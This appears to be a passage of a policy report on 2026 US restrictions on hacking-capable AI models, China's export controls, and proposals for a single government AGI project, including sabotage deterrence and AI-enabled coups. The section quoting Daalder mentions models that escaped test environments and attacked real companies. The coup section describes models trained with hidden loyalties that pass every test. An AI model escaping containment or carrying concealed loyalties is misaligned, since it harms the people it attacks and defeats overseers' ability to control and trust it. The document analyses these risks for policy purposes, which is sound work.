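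The quarrel's influence on the June order is hard to judge. The government also held back OpenAI, which had signed its own contract with the Pentagon, so hostility to Anthropic cannot have been the only motive. But it gave Anthropic an order rather than a request like the one OpenAI received. One explanation is that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. That would make the order look less like revenge, but it would also support the claim that companies cannot really refuse such requests.

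Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the release. A company that knows the standard in advance can build its safeguards to meet it, but one that learns it from a letter on a Friday evening has more reason to stay on good terms with officials. This is a form of the risk that earlier sections called state misuse. It has been mild so far, since the government has used the power to delay products and not to physically harm anyone.

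### How long defenders have

Restricting Mythos gives defenders time only until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run in private and strip of its safeguards. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models an average of about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. At that pace, Chinese models would have matched Mythos in late October, counting from its announcement on 7 April. A four-month lag would have ended in early August, and a seven-month lag in early November.

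The lag in hacking may turn out longer than the average lag over many tests. Almost two years after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the world in January 2025, 80,000 Hours still expected China to match Mythos "within months". Anthropic forecast in June that many companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The date also depends on whether the companies that catch up release their weights.

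Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued in 2025 that governments should spend less effort trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading, which would become harder as the capabilities got cheaper, and more effort preparing for their spread. On this view, a restriction is useful only to the extent that people prepare while it lasts.

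By that standard, the first buffer helped somewhat with commercial software but little with open-source software. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported, roughly 100 a month. They would have had to work about eight times as fast to patch them all within six and a half months. At the same rate, and with no new reports, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog.

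In May Anthropic said that maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, which is not especially slow. But each project has only a few people to check reports and write fixes, and a model can produce new reports all day. At the recent rate, an extra month of restricted access would allow about 100 more patches, or 2 per cent of the flaws reported by November. Paying for more maintainers might achieve more than delaying the next model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits can be used to write patches as well as to find flaws, but not to pay volunteers.

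The unrepaired flaws are also a risk. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers. The maintainers already knew about some of the rest, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many others. A thief who stole the list would have far more flaws than the 207 exploits in the RAND study, although most would still need work to turn into attacks. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people, possibly including hostile groups, are finding the same flaws.

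An attacker with a model like Mythos would probably find many of the flaws that Mythos found, and most of those in open-source projects would still be unpatched. Better-funded software may have been patched faster. In May, companies using a public Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The two figures cover different kinds of software, and the companies' flaws may have been easier to fix. Still, they suggest that wide access to a slightly weaker model can help defence more than narrow access to the strongest one, if the model's users can change the code.

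### Controls in China

The American framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. They are influenced much more by the Chinese government, which has itself started to restrict hacking models. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models it considers "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

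Some companies acted before the rules were final. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and Alibaba released the latest version of its main model, Qwen, without the weights. If others follow, the gap between American models and the best open-weight ones could grow even while Chinese laboratories catch up. That would give defenders more time than the average of six and a half months, but it would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, so attackers do not need a model as strong as Mythos to find AI useful.

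Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Distillation can transfer selected skills, though not everything a leading model can do. The risk of distillation is a better reason for the United States to restrict the strongest hacking models than fear of individual criminals, because any public user could collect answers to train a rival model. Safeguards that block hacking answers should reduce this risk for models such as Fable by keeping those answers out of rivals' training data.

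An export ban would not stop the Chinese government from using the same models itself. Charles Li, an analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson, says that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets. Two rival governments may therefore end up with strong hacking models while most other countries have to ask one of them for help with defence. Each rival would have some reason to fear retaliation from the other, but hospitals in third countries would still be waiting for somebody to patch their software.

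## Proposals for a single government AI project

The American access rules of 2026 leave private companies to build the most powerful AI models. Some people want the government to build or own them instead, perhaps in one project that absorbs the leading companies. Most of these proposals concern systems that may not exist yet, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do nearly all mental work as well as people can, or superintelligence, which would do it far better.

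### The case for merging the companies' work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the idea famous in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published by Faster, Please!, outlines his scenario, in which Washington brings AI laboratories and leading cloud-computing companies into a voluntary consortium as AI approaches superintelligence. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

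One of Aschenbrenner's main worries was that the companies guarded their weights and research too poorly to keep them from Chinese spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on interviews with over 100 specialists, including people who had run hacking campaigns for governments, and found severe weaknesses in the security of advanced AI.

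A government can help AI companies with security without owning them. Its agencies could vet staff and test defences at several companies at once. Government institutions also leak secrets, as when Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb research from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and when the NSA lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool it had developed.

A better argument for merging is that there would be fewer places to steal models from. Suppose five companies have models of similar strength, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of having its weights stolen. The chance that thieves get at least one copy is then about 9.6 per cent a year. With a single project that had the same security, it would be 2 per cent. However, spies who now divide their efforts among five targets could all concentrate on one. If that made a theft there almost five times as likely, the advantage would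 disappear. The thieves would also get the pooled work of all five companies. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the British research group Forethought, finds it unclear whether one project would be more secure than several.

Merging sites does not necessarily reduce the number of people with access. If the new project kept everyone, it would have as many potential insiders as the companies had combined, and each might have access to more. To reduce access, the project would have to dismiss people or restrict what they could see, which separate companies could also do.

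Supporters also expect a merger to end the race between American companies, which gives each company a reason to release a model before its safeguards are ready. Forethought agrees that this race would end, but thinks a single government project might frighten China into moving faster.

### The calls for state control in 2026

Most of the people who called for state control of AI in 2026 had other reasons and wanted other arrangements. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, wrote *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* just after Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and attacked real companies. He argues that governments do not leave nuclear weapons to the market, so they should also own and regulate AI, which its own builders call comparably dangerous. He says he has no tidy policy to offer, but he suggests that the European Union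 could buy Anthropic. That would increase the number of governments with advanced AI, because Europe would gain a leading laboratory while OpenAI and Google stayed American.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Daalder himself concedes that a bomb needs fissile material and visible factories, while the barriers around advanced AI are falling every month. If AI has no similar bottleneck, as one of Daalder's readers objected, buying the AI companies would secure only the copies of their models that they still control.

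The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go further than Daalder. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 2026 column, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took his proposal for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence.

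Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the act might let the president force companies to accept contracts, and might also let him take over so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train an advanced model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Confiscation would be harder still, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman's argument is mainly about the power of a few rich men. He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but seizing it under a defence law could bring the two even closer.

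Other proposals would leave several developers in place. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who did not co-write that article, proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax.

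The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. A government that owned half of OpenAI could still let the company sell its models to the public, while the export order of June 2026 cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models even though the government owned no shares in the company. The risk of misuse depends more on who can access the weights, and who can overrule those people, than on who collects the profits.

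Some AI company leaders are not wholly opposed to a government project. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman as saying in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this was unlikely on the current path.

### Objections from Ball and Thierer

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, opposes a government monopoly on AI. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reports that he fears it could lead to "very scary outcomes". Ball also warned that intelligence agencies overseeing AI in secret could decide who may use the best models. He now works for OpenAI, which would lose its independence under such a monopoly.

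According to TBPN Digest (2026), Ball accepts that the government will probably have to oversee the leading companies, but he thinks it can do so without owning or controlling them. In an interview with Wiblin, he called the use of AI for bioweapons research a real threat and also worried about the power of AI companies worth $50 trillion.

Adam Thierer makes a broader case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He objects even to the government holding shares in AI companies. He thinks officials would choose which firms succeed, companies would compete for political favour, and the United States would lose its lead. He also fears that officials would use their influence to control the information people get from models. As an example of political pressure, he says the Trump administration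 used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open.

Thierer's argument about innovation leaves open whether a merger would make catastrophe more likely, because a state project might be slow to produce both tools that repair software and tools that attack it. When Lysenko's theories dominated Soviet biology, they held back the country's germ weapons as well as its medicine. Thierer's warning about political pressure is more relevant here, because a government that pressures a company to keep a steel plant open might also pressure one to help the government stay in power.

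### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, object to a single American project because they think rivals would attack it. China would fear that the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence, endangering everyone, or keep control of it and dominate China. Either fear would give China a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

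They think it could. A satellite can spot a huge data centre, and nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival government could respond in stages:

1. spy on the developer's staff and communications
2. secretly damage the training process, or steal the weights
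3. openly attack the data centre's computers, cooling or power supply by hacking
4. bomb the data centre or its power stations
5. threaten other targets or widen the conflict

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each government would expect others to sabotage any attempt to monopolise superintelligence, so it would have less reason to try. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to agree on what each stage of attack means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that only runs ordinary chatbots.

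Terrorists' behaviour is harder to predict, so the strategy relies instead on keeping the means of attack away from them. Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence that named the recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. The chips could also measure how long signals took to reach known landmarks, to show roughly which country they were in. Companies would guard their weights more closely and build safeguards into the models they sold.

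A government does not need its own superintelligence to sabotage a rival's. A country with good hackers and long-range missiles could threaten an American data centre even if its own models were years behind. The counter-coalition argument therefore has two separate requirements. Several governments must have the means of sabotage to deter one another, and control over chips and weights must be concentrated to protect against terrorists.

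*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage one another. Others may find a security hole that a spy agency leaves open, as happened with some of the NSA's tools. If a government steals a rival's model weights, thieves can also steal them from that government.

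Secrecy also undermines deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage might go unnoticed. But a developer who blames a bug has no reason to be deterred. They accept that deterrence requires each side to know the other is ready to attack. A government would then have to announce its threat or let an attack be noticed, and either could start a crisis.

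States would also find it hard to decide which projects justify an attack. The data centres that might train a superintelligence can also train and run commercial models, and a rival could reach a dangerous level of ability through ordinary product releases. Each step might look too minor to justify bombing another nuclear power. Better training methods could make the problem worse by letting developers use fewer chips or spread them across many small sites.

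The nuclear record is not encouraging. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not, and China built a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model for covert sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges without ending the programme. In 2026 Daalder said the United States was in the middle of a war to keep Iran from building a bomb. Sabotage may delay a determined government without making it give up, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

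The plan for stopping terrorists looks sounder, because advanced chips are expensive in large numbers and a few factories make nearly all of them. It works best against people who want to train a new model. Someone who downloads an existing model needs far fewer chips, so the plan also depends on governments stopping developers from publishing dangerous weights. China would have to take part, since most of its leading AI companies publish their weights. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of some hacking models, which suggests that it may see a common interest, though its main aim may be to keep those models for itself.

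### How AI could remove a check on rulers

Forethought has a different objection, that a single project would concentrate too much power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

A ruler currently needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to fire, officials to process arrests and engineers to keep the power on. A coup can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems took over most of this work, a ruler would no longer need people's consent, and much would depend on whether the systems obeyed the law or the person giving the orders. An army of machines built to follow its commander without question would remove the protection that people's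 ability to refuse now provides, which constitutions have not had to spell out.

The designers might intend the systems to obey the law and still fail. Someone with enough access to the training process could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in every test but served that person at a critical moment. If developers then used the model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The government might buy these systems for its army and ministries without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis.

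A group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best models to itself. Thousands of copies of them could plan a coup, find flaws in military networks, design weapons or write propaganda, while the group's opponents had nothing comparable. The group would not have to trust many human helpers, which removes another check, because conspiracies often fail when someone involved talks or changes his mind.

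A single project makes each of these easier. One chain of command would decide how to train the models that the whole government relied on. No outside laboratory would have an equally capable model to look for hidden loyalties in its models. Secrecy would keep most legislators and judges from understanding what the systems could do, much as it kept senators from understanding the American germ weapons programme until 1969. A researcher who objected to the work could not leave for a competitor and might go to prison for describing it to a newspaper.

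Nobody is known to have carried out a coup this way, so the argument relies on reasoning about future systems. It is weakest if AI stays unreliable enough that armies and ministries still need most of their people. A coup counts as a risk of state misuse because, even if it doesn't cause mass deaths itself, it could bring a malicious actor to power or remove the people who would stop an existing ruler from committing mass murder.

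Even a small increase in this risk could outweigh the gain in security. In the example of the five companies, merging them cut the yearly chance of theft from 9.6 per cent to 2 per cent. If one theft in twenty led to a catastrophe, the merger would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.38 percentage points a year. If the merger also made an equally bad catastrophe caused by the government more likely, and that increase was larger than 0.38 points a year, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure either change well enough to be confident which is larger.

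### Whether companies could do the same

Supporters of a state project can reply that private companies are no safer. An AI company's chief executive, whom voters cannot remove, could give its models a hidden loyalty or keep the best ones for himself. Davidson and colleagues include the heads of AI companies among the people who might try to seize power. A company that supplied models to the army could be especially dangerous because it would not need its own army.

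Competition limits what one company can do while others are close behind. Its rivals could test its models, hire its unhappy staff and sell the government something better. The government could also raid its offices and cut off its electricity. A state project would combine the most capable models with the police, the army and the authority to classify evidence. It would therefore remove the strongest outside check on the companies without replacing it.

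This answer holds only if there are several strong companies. If AI began to do most AI research, the leading company might pull so far ahead that the others could no longer check its work, and the government might not understand that work well enough to intervene. Such a private monopoly could be as bad as a public one, or worse if its models were already running much of the government. Taking over the company might then be the least bad choice, though breaking it up or giving other institutions access to its models would address the danger more directly.

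Keeping the companies private does not guarantee their independence. A government that can keep a model off the market has considerable influence over its developer, and the leaders of a few companies could cooperate with a president who wanted their help. Forethought prefers several projects, each protected from theft with government help. That would keep much of the security benefit without creating a single chain of command, as long as the officials who help with security do not end up running the laboratories.

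### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but asks how to make a central project safer if it does. She proposes seven features:

- Staff report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.
- Leaders and technical staff can both halt the work in an emergency, and it cannot move to a new stage without evidence that this is safe.
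- A board of technical experts can veto major decisions, under powers that Congress gives it by law.
- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of a catastrophe.
- A division for foreign affairs tracks rivals and prepares for emergencies such as the theft of weights or an attempt to seize power from within.
- Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement on limits.
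- The board sets limits on what the project may let AI do in its own research.

The reporting rules are the most detailed. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also object to a decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and somebody would have to both record and resolve the objection.

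These measures would help with accidents and with leaders who wanted to act responsibly but lacked information, but they would help much less against a malicious leader. If the president were planning a coup, faster communication with the White House would not help stop him, and he could learn from reports of new abilities how his models could help him. The board offers better protection because its powers would come from Congress, although the president might try to choose its members or ignore its decisions. The project would need some people outside his control who could inspect the models and speak to Congress.

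Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards aimed more directly at coups. They want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several independent institutions to have access to the strongest systems. Shared access would give courts, legislators or opposition parties some help in resisting a coup, but it would also create more places from which a system could leak. Letting these institutions use the systems remotely, as Glasswing's members do, would limit that risk, but whoever ran the computers could cut off their access.

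Barnett and Scher think the safeguards would not be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to prepare to halt advanced AI everywhere. Their report compares four paths and rates each for four kinds of risk.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
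| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The misuse category covers much less than this question requires, so the low rating there supports a national project less than it seems to. A government that used AI to entrench itself would be counted under lock-in, where the project rates worse than private companies. The ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, so the table is useful for understanding their view but less useful as evidence for it.

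They conclude that every path except a halt carries an unacceptable risk. For a national project, they list seven hard tasks, including staying ahead of other countries, keeping the models from terrorists, avoiding war and preventing a power grab. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all seven would be about 48 per cent. But the tasks are connected. For example, a bigger lead might allow more time for safety but also give China more reason to attack.

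The halt they prefer would still concentrate some control. Governments would have to know where nearly all advanced chips were and agree to punish anyone who broke the rules. Several governments would share that power and watch one another, which should make it harder to abuse than a national monopoly. But they would first have to reach an agreement, as they failed to do over the Baruch Plan in 1946.

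### The cost of waiting

Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if a government responds to this uncertainty by waiting, it may lose the power to act. He imagines an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size and moves nearly all advanced chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. This would be feasible today because training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, most of them in a fairly small number of large sites.

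Training methods are improving, however. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slower rate somebody could train an equally capable one on a single chip in about ten and a half years, with the training run itself taking no longer than it does now. At the faster rate, this would be possible in less than three years. Progress may well slow before then, but inspectors would lose track of training long before it needed only one chip.

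Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A few chips may be enough to run it, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it might not be able to prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of such models rather than count on containing them afterwards.

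He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint and judges five almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, entirely new kinds of AI, and the creation, public release or independent spread of a dangerous model. Six others, including the wide dispersal of chips, would be difficult to reverse. He expects the remaining four, such as a refusal to admit inspectors, to be reversible.

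His argument does not favour a national project. A secret state programme would put many chips in military sites that foreign inspectors could not enter, and it would give other governments a reason to hide their own chips. Once each side suspected the other, even an honest denial would be hard to verify, as it was with germ weapons after 1969. A government that wants to keep an international agreement possible would do better to record where chips go and keep its largest data centres open to some form of inspection.

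Those steps are fairly cheap, but they also give the government a list of everyone able to train a powerful model. A ruler could use that list to shut down independent developers and create the monopoly that Forethought fears. Giving foreign inspectors, courts or legislators access to the same records would reduce that danger, since they could object if the government enforced the limit on everyone but itself.

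Barnett admits that the point of no return may pass without anyone recognising it. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more harmful one, even if it could do little damage itself. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads AI at Meta, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. If he is right, companies may soon train models that meet Barnett's definition before governments have agreed on how to count the chips.
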